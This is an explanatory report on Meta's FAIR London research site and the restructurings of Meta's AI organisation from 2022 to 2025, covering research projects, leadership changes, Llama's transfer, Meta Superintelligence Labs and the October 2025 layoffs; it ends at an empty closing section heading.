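# Meta FAIR London through Meta's AI restructurings, 2022 to 2025

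## What was FAIR London before the reorganizations began?

FAIR (Fundamental AI Research, originally Facebook AI Research) is a research lab at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was itself called Facebook until 2021. The lab has sites in several countries. FAIR London consists of the FAIR researchers at Meta's London offices, not Meta's other AI staff in the city.

Between 2022 and 2025, Meta moved FAIR from one division to another, gave its best-known language models to a product group, and cut its staff. Most of the public evidence about these changes concerns FAIR as a whole, so their effect on London is hard to judge. The years before 2022 are somewhat better documented and provide the baseline.

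### Founding and working model

Mark Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded FAIR in December 2013. LeCun was a pioneer of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He became the lab's director but kept a part-time professorship at New York University (Agence France-Presse, *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*, 2013). The lab's stated mission was to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all" (Goldman, *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, 2025).

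In practice, "open" meant that FAIR's researchers published their papers early and gave away much of what they built. In a December 2018 post marking the lab's fifth anniversary, Facebook listed code, data sets and tools the lab had released. They included PyTorch, a software framework that developers around the world were using to build neural networks.

Researchers also had a large say in what they worked on. When Facebook announced a round of hires in July 2018, it wrote that they had "the freedom to control their own agenda". A former FAIR researcher who left in 2021 told Goldman that you could pitch a project to your manager, in robotics or vision or speech, and "just do it". William Falcon, who did part of his PhD at FAIR in 2019, compared the work to a professor's, but with far more compute (processor time for training and testing models) and better pay. He also called it a honeymoon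 period.

These accounts call for some caution, because Facebook was recruiting when it described the lab this way, and the former employees were looking back in 2025 on a place some of them missed. Still, the company and its former staff agree on the main point, the freedom to do exploratory research, and Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), by the lab's then head Joelle Pineau, again described that freedom as central to FAIR.

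FAIR still had ties to the business. Its work contributed to photo tagging and content moderation, and by December 2018 it was part of a larger Facebook AI organization that also handled applied research and technology development. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team the company laid off in 2022, favored a different model. He told Goldman that companies wanting fundamental research should give universities money without conditions and keep their own labs close to their products. FAIR took a middle course, running its own labs but staffing them partly with professors who stayed at their universities.

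### How the London site grew

Accounts differ on when FAIR first had people in London. Goldman lists the city among the lab's first locations, alongside Menlo Park and Manhattan. This matches the founding announcement. Agence France-Presse reported in December 2013 that Facebook was building the team in New York, London and Menlo Park. But the announcement doesn't establish that the London site was already operating, and The Conversation wrote that same week that the details of the lab there were "still unclear".

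When FAIR opened its Paris lab eighteen months later, in June 2015, Facebook (2015) no longer listed London. It said the new team would work with FAIR's teams in Menlo Park and New York, and mentioned no others. Research Professional News (2015) described Paris as the company's third such laboratory and its first in Europe. One or two researchers could have had desks in London without either source mentioning them, but FAIR does not seem to have had a London lab in any ordinary sense by then.

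The next evidence comes from individual researchers. Meta's staff page *Benjamin Graham* lists a research scientist in London who joined FAIR in July 2016, but it does not say where he first worked. Iasonas Kokkinos, a computer scientist at University College London (UCL), says he was a FAIR research scientist from 2016 to 2018, but does not name a site. The office certainly existed by July 2018, when Vanian (2018), in *Facebook's Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs*, called London an existing office that the latest hires would join. Facebook therefore planned for London from the start, and FAIR probably began work there between mid-2015 and mid-2018. The two researchers' start dates make 2016 a reasonable guess, but they do not establish it.

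FAIR London began to take its later shape in early July 2018, when Facebook took on the team of Bloomsbury AI, a London startup whose software read documents and answered questions about them. Guillaume Bouchard, Luis Ulloa and Sebastian Riedel had founded the company in 2015, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook acquires UK AI and natural language startup* (2018), which gives an outside estimate of $23 million to $30 million for the price.

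The trade press expected Facebook to use Bloomsbury AI's technology against fake news and abusive posts. ITPro's *Facebook boosts smart tech with Bloomsbury AI buy* raised the possibility but noted that the company had not said how it would use the team. The startup had a product, but two weeks later Facebook listed the team among its FAIR hires and said they would continue research on text understanding and reasoning.

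In the same announcement, Facebook said that Andrea Vedaldi, an associate professor of engineering science at Oxford who co-led the university's Visual Geometry Group, would join FAIR. He was to study how machines can learn from large collections of unlabeled images and reason about three-dimensional shape. He kept his Oxford post and continued to teach there, and Facebook promised to fund PhD scholarships for several of his students.

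No public headcount for FAIR London was found for any year before the reorganizations. FAIR had about 170 staff worldwide in July 2018, according to LeCun in Vanian, and around 1,000 by April 2025, according to a Financial Times figure that Goldman repeats. Neither total is broken down by city.

### What London worked on

The best single description of the site is in Facebook's *FAIR unveils U.K. PhD program in partnership with UCL* (February 23, 2021), which said that FAIR London was well known for 3D computer vision, "knowledge intensive and multilingual NLP" (natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language), and reinforcement learning. The list comes from the lab's own managers, but published papers support it. The papers rarely give the city where each author worked, so some projects can be tied to London more firmly than others.

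3D computer vision is the attempt to recover the shape of objects and scenes from ordinary flat images. *Common Objects in 3D* (Reizenstein, Shapovalov and colleagues, 2021) presented a data set for training such systems. Earlier methods had learned mostly from synthetic objects, because real ones with accurate 3D measurements were scarce. The team paid online workers to film everyday objects while walking a full circle around them. Software then worked out the camera's position in each of 100 frames per video and, where it could, rebuilt the object's surface as a cloud of points. A partly manual check removed the 18% of videos with unreliable camera tracking, leaving 1.5 million frames from nearly 19,000 videos of 50 kinds of object. The team also trained a new model on the data, which reconstructed objects from a few views better than the 14 methods they compared it with.

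The paper's connection to London is an inference, because the paper lists its authors' affiliations only as Facebook AI Research and UCL. But three of the Facebook authors also published with Graham, whom Meta lists in London, and two of those three also published with Vedaldi.

Knowledge-intensive language processing covers tasks that a person could not reasonably do without looking something up, while multilingual work concerns systems that work in many languages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the best-known project of the first kind, came partly from London. Its first author, Patrick Lewis, was a PhD student at the London site, and two of his co-authors, Riedel and Tim Rocktäschel, were FAIR London researchers. Other co-authors worked elsewhere in FAIR or at New York University.

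Language models store facts in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes the facts hard to inspect or update. To address this, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built a system with a second memory outside the model, consisting of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever picks out the passages that best match a question, typically five or ten. A generator takes the question together with each passage and produces candidate answers. The system weights each candidate by how well its passage matched the question and adds up the results. Swapping in a newer index of passages updates the system's knowledge without retraining the model.

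On Natural Questions, a standard test of factual questions, the London-led system answered 44.5% of questions exactly right. A model with no outside memory scored 34.5%, even though it had 11 billion parameters and the London-led system's generator had only about 400 million. Human judges also compared 452 pairs of generated quiz questions. They rated the London-led system's question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain generator's in 7.1%.

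In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, acting in an environment and adjusting its behavior to earn more reward. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game first released in 1987, into such an environment. The game generates new levels each time, so a program cannot succeed by memorizing a route and has to learn skills that carry over to dungeons it has never seen. The baseline agents each trained for a billion steps and learned some early skills. With one of the four characters tested, the agent found the staircase to the next level about 77% of the time. The team considered winning the whole game out of reach for the foreseeable future at the time. Two of its members, Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette, were researchers at FAIR London and also held posts at UCL.

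### Dual affiliation and the PhD program

Under a policy Facebook called dual affiliation, some researchers, including LeCun and Pineau, worked for both the company and a university and split their week between them. In London, the known cases by 2021 were Vedaldi at Oxford and Riedel, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette at UCL.

LeCun told Fortune in July 2018 that Facebook opened labs near the universities where it was recruiting because many professors did not want to move to California. Professors kept their academic positions and gained engineering support that a university could not offer. Facebook needed them to keep teaching because their students were its future recruits, and LeCun said that stripping a department of its staff would "kill the pipeline". Facebook also said it was giving millions in funding to the universities it had hired from, though it did not say how much went to Oxford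 or UCL.

The PhD program formalized the student side of this by bringing to Britain a scheme that FAIR already ran in France, the United States and Canada. The partnership with UCL was to last four years, starting with four students, with room to add more each year after. Students would split their time between UCL and Facebook, and each would have mentors at FAIR London. Facebook promised that their projects would "not only get published" but also regularly become open source. Yihong Chen reports completing a PhD through the program under Riedel and Pontus Stenetorp, who led UCL's language processing group.

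An office built this way depends on publication and on freedom over its research agenda, both of which an ordinary engineering team can do without. A professor's standing and a student's thesis rest on work that other people can read, so a lab that stopped publishing would have little to offer either of them. A doctoral project also runs for years and does not survive being redirected toward a product every few months. In the 2021 announcement, Lewis praised the "bottom-up" research at FAIR and said the program's continuity allowed longer projects than a summer internship could. He was speaking in his employer's publicity, but this is the only account of the working model from inside the London site.

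The dual affiliates also had university posts to fall back on, so they had less to lose by leaving Meta than colleagues with a single employer. The arrangement that made the London lab easy to staff may therefore have made its researchers more likely to leave. This is an inference from the contracts, and it can be checked against the researchers' later careers.

Only the company could supply the compute, and Lewis named FAIR's computing cluster first among its attractions. Projects varied a good deal in how much they needed. The retrieval system needed only a fairly small generator and parts that others had already trained, and Küttler and colleagues chose NetHack partly because it takes little compute to run. The 3D work needed much more. Reizenstein and colleagues used 43,819 hours of graphics-processor time, or five years on a single processor, just to reconstruct the objects in their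 videos.

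## How did FAIR's place in Meta change from 2022 to 2024?

FAIR London depended on Meta for its compute, and therefore on FAIR's standing within the company. In less than two years, Meta twice gave FAIR a new boss. Between those two changes, it transferred Llama, the family of large language models FAIR had begun, to a product group.

### June 2022: the move into Reality Labs

Until June 2022 FAIR belonged to a central AI organization, alongside teams that applied AI to Meta's products. Jerome Pesenti led the organization and had been vice president of AI for four years, according to Heath's *Meta’s head of AI to depart in group reorg*. On June 2, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, announced in a post that the company was breaking the organization up (Meta, 2022). He wrote that Pesenti himself had recognized that centralization, despite its advantages, made it hard to integrate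 AI deeply into the products. The product groups would now own their AI systems, on condition that they also kept advancing the technology. Pesenti would leave later that month.

The applied teams moved to different parts of Meta. Those working on recommendations, advertising and user protection joined product engineering, and the augmented reality team joined Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division. Responsible AI, which tried to reduce bias in the company's models, joined the Social Impact team, which according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* built tools for nonprofits.

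FAIR moved whole into Reality Labs Research, with its charter "unchanged" and with Joelle Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun still in charge. Meta did not scatter the lab across its products, though that article's subtitle, which refers to Meta restructuring its "AI research teams", could easily give that impression. The Decoder's *Meta AI research becomes part of Metaverse's Reality Labs division* made the distinction and also reported the lab's change of name.

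FAIR's leaders now reported to Bosworth, who ran Reality Labs, but this seems to have changed little day to day. In a January 2024 interview with Heath, published in *Inside Meta's big AI reorg*, Zuckerberg said that FAIR had "operated pretty independently" and that he didn't think its leaders went to Bosworth's staff meetings. He had reason to play down the connection, because he had just taken FAIR out of Reality Labs and Heath was asking what the division had lost. Pineau also gained some influence in 2022, as head of a new group that assessed AI progress across the company. However, Goldman writes that the move into Reality Labs prompted many FAIR researchers to leave, though she gives no number.

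Bosworth did not mention London in his post. Since FAIR moved as a unit, its London researchers presumably moved into Reality Labs too, at least formally.

### 2023: GenAI takes over Llama

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022, and Meta had no comparable product. Two weeks earlier, Meta had introduced Galactica, a language model for scientific work, and shut it down after three days. The New York Times (2023) reported that LeCun warned Zuckerberg in January that Meta should match OpenAI's technology. Late that month, Zuckerberg told executives that he would reorganize parts of the company and move hundreds of employees.

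FAIR already had a suitable model. LeCun's researchers in Paris had built it under the name Genesis, but Meta's legal and policy teams had resisted releasing it. In late February, Meta renamed it LLaMA and offered it to outside researchers. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) described four versions with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests, though it was less than a tenth the size. Smaller models cost less to run, which made them useful for products as well as research.

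On February 27, a few days after the release, Zuckerberg announced GenAI, a "top-level product group" for AI that generates text and images. Its head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, had come from Apple in 2020 and reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, so GenAI was outside FAIR's chain of command. According to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023), the group was meant to get the researchers' language and image models into products such as Instagram more quickly. Researchers on longer-term projects would stay outside the group and continue to publish.

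Barinka (2023) reports in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars* that GenAI started with "dozens of employees" from teams across the company. Meta did not say how many came from FAIR. In *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, McKay summarizes a September 2023 report by the technology news site The Information and says only that GenAI took several people from the lab.

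*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), published that July, gives its authors' affiliation as "GenAI, Meta". They include six of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper and eight of the nine who wrote the Galactica paper. One of the core contributors was Jeremy Reizenstein, first author of the 3D data set that probably came from London. Being listed on the paper doesn't prove that someone moved to GenAI permanently, but GenAI clearly built on existing language-model teams.

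Accounts differ on when Llama moved from FAIR to GenAI. Goldman credits FAIR with Llama 2 and says that a GenAI team under Manohar Paluri took over afterward. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, credits GenAI with Llama 2, and the affiliation on the Llama 2 paper supports him. The move had therefore happened by July 2023, although people who had worked on the first Llama also worked on Llama 2.

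The models' purpose changed as well. Meta had offered the first Llama to researchers, but it licensed Llama 2 for commercial use and added a version tuned for conversation. LeCun, FAIR's founder, still had a say in the release. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he later recalled that Meta's leaders debated every week whether to make Llama 2 open, and that he and Bosworth argued hard for it until Zuckerberg agreed.

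### The fight over compute

The best-known dispute over Llama began inside FAIR, before GenAI existed. In 2022, according to McKay, a mostly American FAIR team released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, while the Paris team was working on the much smaller Llama. The Paris researchers felt they were getting too little compute compared with the OPT team. Their complaints went up the chain of command, but the tension remained.

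Bordes, who headed FAIR in Paris, resigned a week before Llama's release, exhausted from working California hours. His exit deepened the split between the Llama and OPT teams, and people left both. Meta then dropped OPT and assigned members of both teams to Llama 2.

Language models this large needed far more compute than most of FAIR's earlier projects. According to the first Llama paper, training the largest version took about 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors, or roughly a million processor-hours. That is more than 20 times the processor-hours Reizenstein's team had used to reconstruct its filmed objects, though the two projects may have used different chips.

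Pineau told The Information that leaders from different parts of the business divided the compute about once a month. She acknowledged "some tension" between the Llama team and others. It's not known whether any of those teams were in London, so it is only a guess that Llama's needs left London's projects with less compute.

By September 2023, about six months after the first Llama paper was published, more than half of the paper's 14 authors had left Meta. The Information attributed this to people with direct knowledge, according to Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama*. The Wall Street Journal, cited by The Decoder, counted six of the 14 as gone or about to leave that year, and also reported that eight of the 19 OPT authors had left. Two of the Llama researchers founded the French startup Mistral AI, and Armand Joulin, a research director at FAIR, went to Apple.

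Goldman, citing The Information, links the departures to the fight over compute, which was probably one cause among several. Rival companies were competing for these researchers, and *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, which summarizes the Journal's reporting, says the losses included layoffs.

People who joined the favored product group also left Meta. By 2025, only Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar remained of the original 14, according to TechRepublic's *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*. Comparing the names shows that the 11 who left included four of the six who had gone on to work on Llama 2. Fortune (2024) reported that Devi Parikh, a senior director, left GenAI around the time that research scientist Abhishek Das left FAIR.

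### January 2024: FAIR joins GenAI under Chris Cox

Pineau had led FAIR since early 2023, according to the South China Morning Post. In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved the lab out of Reality Labs. She and LeCun stopped reporting to Bosworth and began reporting to Cox, who already oversaw GenAI.

In an internal note that Heath obtained, Cox wrote that the change would give Meta "a more coherent AI research portfolio and roadmap". Meta would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking a person can, mainly through Llama. Research would also go through a simpler process for handling legal, policy and brand concerns.

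Zuckerberg told Heath that Bosworth had suggested having Cox alone coordinate FAIR and GenAI, because the two groups were under different executives and questions about their research plans had to go through both. In public, Zuckerberg emphasized a larger ambition, saying that the next generation of services required "full general intelligence", with advances in reasoning, planning, coding and memory. Kahn thought much of this message was aimed at researchers Meta wanted to hire or keep.

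Kahn called the change a merger, and Goldman later wrote that Meta had consolidated FAIR and GenAI into a single group. Zuckerberg described a looser arrangement. He spoke of bringing the two "closer together" while expanding both, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg is the latest billionaire*, and he told Heath that the labs would be "adjacent".

Later evidence supports Zuckerberg's version. About seven years after joining Meta, Pineau described FAIR to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Me, Myself, and AI Episode 908* as a fundamental research team that she led, with labs in the United States and Europe. In May 2025 Cox divided Meta's product-side AI work into two new units. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported that FAIR remained separate from both, except for one multimedia team that moved into the unit responsible for Llama. FAIR could not have remained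 separate if Meta had merged it into GenAI in 2024. Meta combined the top of the reporting line and the planning of research, but FAIR kept its own leader and staff.

Zuckerberg predicted that the change would not "feel that different", while a former FAIR leader described it to Goldman as a "blow". They could both be right, since researchers could continue their projects but the head of their lab now reported to the executive in charge of products. In his note, Cox had also tied the company's largest research goal to a model that FAIR no longer controlled. In London, the only immediate change was probably who Pineau reported to, though this is inferred from what happened to FAIR as a whole.

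### Was FAIR "dying a slow death"?

In April 2025, a week after Pineau announced her resignation, Goldman reported that a former Meta employee had described FAIR as "dying a slow death". Several of the seven former employees she spoke to described a similar decline. They said that since the 2024 change Meta had steadily moved resources from exploratory research to products, and that FAIR got less compute than the generative AI teams. Goldman also reported that at least eight top researchers had left in the previous year.

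Compute figures would be the best test of this, but Meta told Goldman that it does not comment on compute allocation. Even if the former employees were right about FAIR's share, the lab may not have had less compute than before, because a smaller share of a much larger supply could still be an increase. Zuckerberg had said in January 2024 that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The complaint had also reversed since 2023, when the Journal's sources said language-model researchers were struggling to get processors and engineering help.

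Not all of the former employees were well placed to judge the 2024 change. Goldman gives dates for four of them, and three seem to have left before FAIR moved under Cox: one researcher left in 2021, another left in 2023, and William Falcon was at FAIR in 2019. They may well have heard about later events from friends still at the lab, but secondhand knowledge is weaker evidence than having been there. The fourth, Erik Meijer, did not leave Meta until around the spring of 2024, according to Fortune.

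Three of the former employees broadly accepted that products now came first and did not regret the change. Falcon called the return to building products a "natural evolution". Meijer said it would be "great if FAIR disappears". A former FAIR researcher expected the lab to survive, reasoning that companies alternate between exploring new ideas and exploiting old ones, and keep research teams ready for the next shift.

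LeCun, who was running FAIR temporarily, told Goldman that the lab was at "a new beginning". With GenAI handling products, FAIR could return to long-term work on what he called advanced machine intelligence, meaning machines that understand the world, reason and plan. This is plausible, since the contest between Llama and OPT had shown how much trouble large language models could cause inside a research lab. But LeCun had long doubted that such models would lead to human-level intelligence, so he had less reason than most to regret losing Llama.

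LeCun's optimism faded, and he later said, according to French Tech Journal, that FAIR got pulled into the short-term objectives of Meta's language-model work in 2025. The Information also reported that Meta pressed the lab that year to contribute more to products and share less of its research. LeCun dates the damage later than the changes that Goldman's sources blamed.

FAIR was several times larger by April 2025 than in 2018, and it was still producing prominent research. Meta pointed to Segment Anything, a 2023 system for picking out the objects in an image. "Slow death" is therefore too strong a description of the period up to the end of 2024. But FAIR had lost control of the AI models that mattered most to Meta's leadership, and many of the people who built them had left.

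London probably lost less from the handover than Paris, where Llama began. It was more exposed to the broader shift the former employees described, because much of its known work was the kind of exploratory research they said Meta no longer favored.

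## What happened to FAIR in 2025?

FAIR began 2025 under Joelle Pineau, who reported to Chris Cox. By the end of the year, the lab had a new head who reported to a different executive, it had lost staff in a large round of layoffs, and LeCun had set out to start his own company.

### Pineau leaves and Fergus returns

On April 1 Pineau announced that she would leave at the end of May, after eight years at Meta. She wrote that, with the AI race accelerating and Meta preparing for its next chapter, it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work" (Fortune, *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach*, 2025). She did not name a new employer. The Jerusalem Post reported that she planned to take some time to reflect first.

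The heise online article *Head of AI research leaves Meta* called Pineau's reason for leaving "not entirely clear". It also noted that she thanked three former superiors but did not mention LeCun, although the two had celebrated an anniversary of FAIR's Paris team together in February. The omission is thin evidence of a quarrel. Pineau told Goldman that Meta still strongly supported exploratory research and FAIR as a distinct organization, and that the time was "simply right for me personally".

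Pineau may have resigned over compute and priorities, which former FAIR staff complained about, though she did not voice these complaints herself. The troubles of Llama 4 are a less likely reason, because the product group GenAI had built it. Meta released the model only days after she announced her resignation, and it drew criticism for a rushed launch and possibly inflated test results.

Maginative's *Joelle Pineau, Head of Meta's AI Research, Announces Departure* quotes a Meta statement that praised Pineau as "an important voice for open source" and said the company was looking for a replacement. LeCun ran the lab in the meantime.

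Before Pineau's last day, Meta chose Rob Fergus, who had helped LeCun set up FAIR, to lead the lab. He had spent six years at Facebook as a research scientist and then five at Google DeepMind as a research director. According to Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*, he thanked Pineau on LinkedIn and reaffirmed Meta's long-term commitment to AI. The article describes his aim as moving FAIR toward "human-level" experiences with technology, close to the goal LeCun had set for it in April. It also presents the appointment as a sign that Meta meant to build on its existing AI work. That interpretation was reasonable in May, but events over the summer made it less convincing.

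### The May split

On May 27, Cox reorganized Meta's AI staff outside FAIR. Connor Hayes took charge of an AI products team responsible for the Meta AI assistant, AI Studio, and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of GenAI, and Amir Frenkel co-led a second unit, AGI Foundations, which was to develop the Llama models and improve their reasoning, multimedia and voice abilities.

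Cox wrote in his memo that he wanted to give each organization "more ownership" and to reduce the teams' dependence on one another. Meta hoped that smaller teams would develop products faster. According to Axios, the company cut no jobs and no executives left as part of the change.

FAIR stayed separate but lost one multimedia team to AGI Foundations. This was a much smaller loss than Llama, but in both cases Meta moved a group closer to its products after the group's work had become useful to its main models. Axios did not report how many people moved or where they were based, so it is unclear whether any worked in London.

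### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Cox's arrangement lasted about five weeks. In a June 30 memo, Zuckerberg told staff that he was putting all of Meta's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Its stated aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms humans at most mental tasks. Fortune (2025) published the memo in full and linked the overhaul to Llama 4's disappointing results and the repeated delays to Behemoth, the largest model in the series.

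Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, which labels data for training AI systems, to lead the division. Wang came to Meta as part of a $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, was to partner with him and run AI products and applied research. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) pointed out that Wang was not a computer scientist, which might not go over well with Meta's researchers, many of whom had already left.

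Zuckerberg mentioned FAIR once in the memo, in a list of the teams that MSL would include. He gave far more space to 11 new recruits, seven of whom had built models at OpenAI. He also announced a new lab that would start work on the next generation of models while the existing teams carried on with Llama. Meta would invite a few people from elsewhere in its AI organization to join the new lab. The memo did not mention London or any other FAIR site.

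FAIR's leaders now reported to another new boss, Wang. Bosworth and Cox each ran a large part of the company in which FAIR was a side interest. Wang worked only on AI and had to show results quickly, so he had more reason and more opportunity than they did to direct the lab's research.

LeCun's position also changed. In July, Meta named Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, chief scientist of MSL. A person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2025) that LeCun would remain chief scientist of FAIR and report to Wang. LeCun had not led Llama's development, but Meta now had another chief scientist, responsible for the whole division.

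### An "innovation engine" for TBD Lab

In August Wang divided MSL into four groups. The Information counted this as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months, according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*.

| Group | Leaders | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TBD Lab (for "to be determined") | Alexandr Wang | Training Meta's largest models |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist | Research, with ideas to be passed to TBD Lab |
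| Products and applied research | Nat Friedman | Putting models and research into Meta's products |
| MSL Infrastructure | Aparna Ramani | Data centers, processors and other technical support |

Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations, which was about three months old. Glover (2025), in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, reports that its members were to join the products, infrastructure and FAIR groups. FAIR may therefore have taken in some of the people who had worked on Llama, two years after it lost those models. Wang did not list TBD Lab as a destination for them.

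The more important change was in FAIR's purpose. Wang wrote that the lab would become "an innovation engine for MSL", according to The Verge, as reproduced by techyes. MSL would aim to "integrate and scale many of the research ideas and projects from FAIR" in TBD Lab's larger model runs, each of which trains one large model. Researchers normally test a new method on small models first, because a failed experiment at full size is very expensive.

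Until then, a FAIR project could succeed by being published, even if no product team adopted it. Under Wang's plan, an idea would also need to be useful to TBD Lab, which chose what went into its runs. Glover called this a major shift for a lab that had always worked more like an independent academic one.

Still, Wang wrote of "many" of FAIR's ideas, not all of them, and nothing in the quoted passages prohibits research that TBD Lab cannot use. The arrangement could even have helped some researchers by offering a route to far more compute than FAIR could get for its own experiments. That access could matter because an idea that works in a small model may have little influence if it is never tried in a large one.

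But FAIR would not control that route. The Information expected several of TBD Lab's leaders to be recent hires from OpenAI, Google and Apple, who had no history with FAIR. The Decoder had reported shortly after MSL's launch that the new team worked almost entirely apart from the rest of Meta. If that was still true in August, FAIR's researchers were supposed to supply ideas to people they rarely dealt with.

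The plan also suited some fields better than others. Work on training methods or on reasoning in language models could go straight into a large training run. LeCun's own research was a poor fit because he wanted to replace the approach that those runs were scaling up. Some of London's specialties probably fit better than others. Reinforcement learning is a standard part of training large models. 3D reconstruction has a less obvious place, though TBD Lab was considering an "omni" model that would probably handle images and sound as well as text. This assessment of London is inferred only from its research subjects, and no source describes how FAIR London responded to the memo.

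Around the same time, Meta froze hiring in MSL. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Glover, reported that the freeze covered both outside hires and internal transfers, except those Wang personally approved. A FAIR researcher who wanted to move to TBD Lab to pursue an idea would therefore have needed Wang's permission. Meta described the freeze as ordinary organizational planning after a burst of recruitment.

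Bloomberg reported no layoffs in the August changes. But according to Capital Brief, the New York Times reported that Meta was considering cutting or moving staff because its AI division had grown to thousands of people.

### The October layoffs

Two months later, on October 22, Meta told employees that it was eliminating about 600 jobs in MSL, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). The cuts affected roughly one in five of the division's nearly 3,000 people.

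The cuts fell on FAIR and on Meta's product-related AI and AI infrastructure teams. *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Meta exempted TBD Lab, which employed many of the expensive recent recruits and was still hiring.

Some reports wrongly attribute all 600 job losses to FAIR, but two other parts of the division were also cut. No public figure for FAIR alone was found. The lab had around 1,000 employees in April, so it would have lost about 200 people if it had been cut at the same rate as MSL overall. This is only a rough guide, because TBD Lab's exemption raised the rate for everyone else, FAIR's headcount may have changed since April, and there is no evidence that Meta spread the cuts evenly. Job losses in London also could not simply follow the American timetable, because UK redundancy procedure applied there.

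Wang justified the layoffs by arguing that a smaller team would move faster. He wrote that "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and that each person would have more responsibility and influence. This argument has some merit, because MSL had combined several large organizations within four months, and its researchers and engineers had been through repeated reorganizations. It would also explain why TBD Lab, which was already small, was exempt.

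It explains less convincingly why FAIR in particular had to shrink. A product team may well be slow because too many people have to agree on a launch, but exploratory research consists largely of separate projects, and closing one does not necessarily speed up the others. Meta also kept recruiting for TBD Lab, so it was changing who worked on AI as well as how many people did.

### LeCun leaves to found AMI Labs

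On November 11 the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave Meta and start a company. He left his role later that month. LeCun and journalists have emphasized different reasons for his departure.

LeCun's own explanation was that Meta and the other leading AI companies would eventually reach a dead end by concentrating on large language models. He wanted to build world models, which learn how their surroundings behave, largely from video and other spatial data, and can predict the results of an action. This fits his later complaint about FAIR's short-term objectives that year.

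The press put more weight on LeCun's position in the company. Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*, noted that LeCun reported to Wang instead of Cox after the June reorganization. Smith presented this as part of a deeper disagreement over strategy, in which Zuckerberg wanted to release language models and products quickly while LeCun remained skeptical of language models. The details of LeCun's plans came from the Financial Times, whose sources were people familiar with his conversations.

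The two explanations are compatible, but the disagreement over research is much older than the new reporting line. LeCun had held the same view while working under Cox, and in April he was still optimistic about FAIR. FAIR's role changed between April and November. In April its long-term goal was still LeCun's advanced machine intelligence, but by August Wang wanted it to supply ideas for the large models LeCun doubted. That change would have been reason enough for LeCun to leave, though the change of boss may have hurt as well.

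LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, with Pascale Fung in December 2025 and named it after the goal he had set for FAIR. He became its executive chairman, with Alexandre LeBrun as chief executive. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. It does not expect to sell a product for about five years, which gives its researchers the kind of time that former FAIR employees said Meta no longer offered.

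AMI Labs is based in Paris and has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. FAIR also has offices in Paris, New York and Montreal, so researchers there could join LeCun without moving. AMI Labs has no London office, so FAIR's London staff probably had less incentive to follow him.

### FAIR's position in December 2026

FAIR is still one of MSL's four groups, and Wang still runs MSL. In October 2026 he and Zuckerberg discussed MSL's creation in *Muse Wonder*, an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026). The episode's summary refers to "a complete talent reboot". MSL's main models are now the Muse family, first released in April 2026. Zuckerberg said on the podcast that Meta was training them "end-to-end to be good personal agents", meaning assistants that carry out tasks for their users. If the August 2025 plan still holds, FAIR's ideas are supposed to feed into this work.

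Fergus was still head of FAIR in late June 2026, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). No later report of a successor was found, so he probably still leads the lab.

Dawn Song joined MSL that month as vice president of AI research, but she did not take over FAIR. Song is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Virtue AI, a startup that makes security tools for AI systems. She wrote that she was joining to help shape Meta's AI safety and security work, and she reports to Friedman, not Fergus. Her role is easy to misread because her title is essentially the one Pineau held while running FAIR, and Chow (2026) called her Meta's research chief in the headline *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*.

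Two of her co-founders, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, joined Meta with her. Li also reports to Friedman, while Koyejo reports to Fergus. FAIR was therefore still gaining senior researchers eight months after the layoffs, although Meta placed two of the three founders elsewhere in the division.

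## What happened to London's researchers and research?

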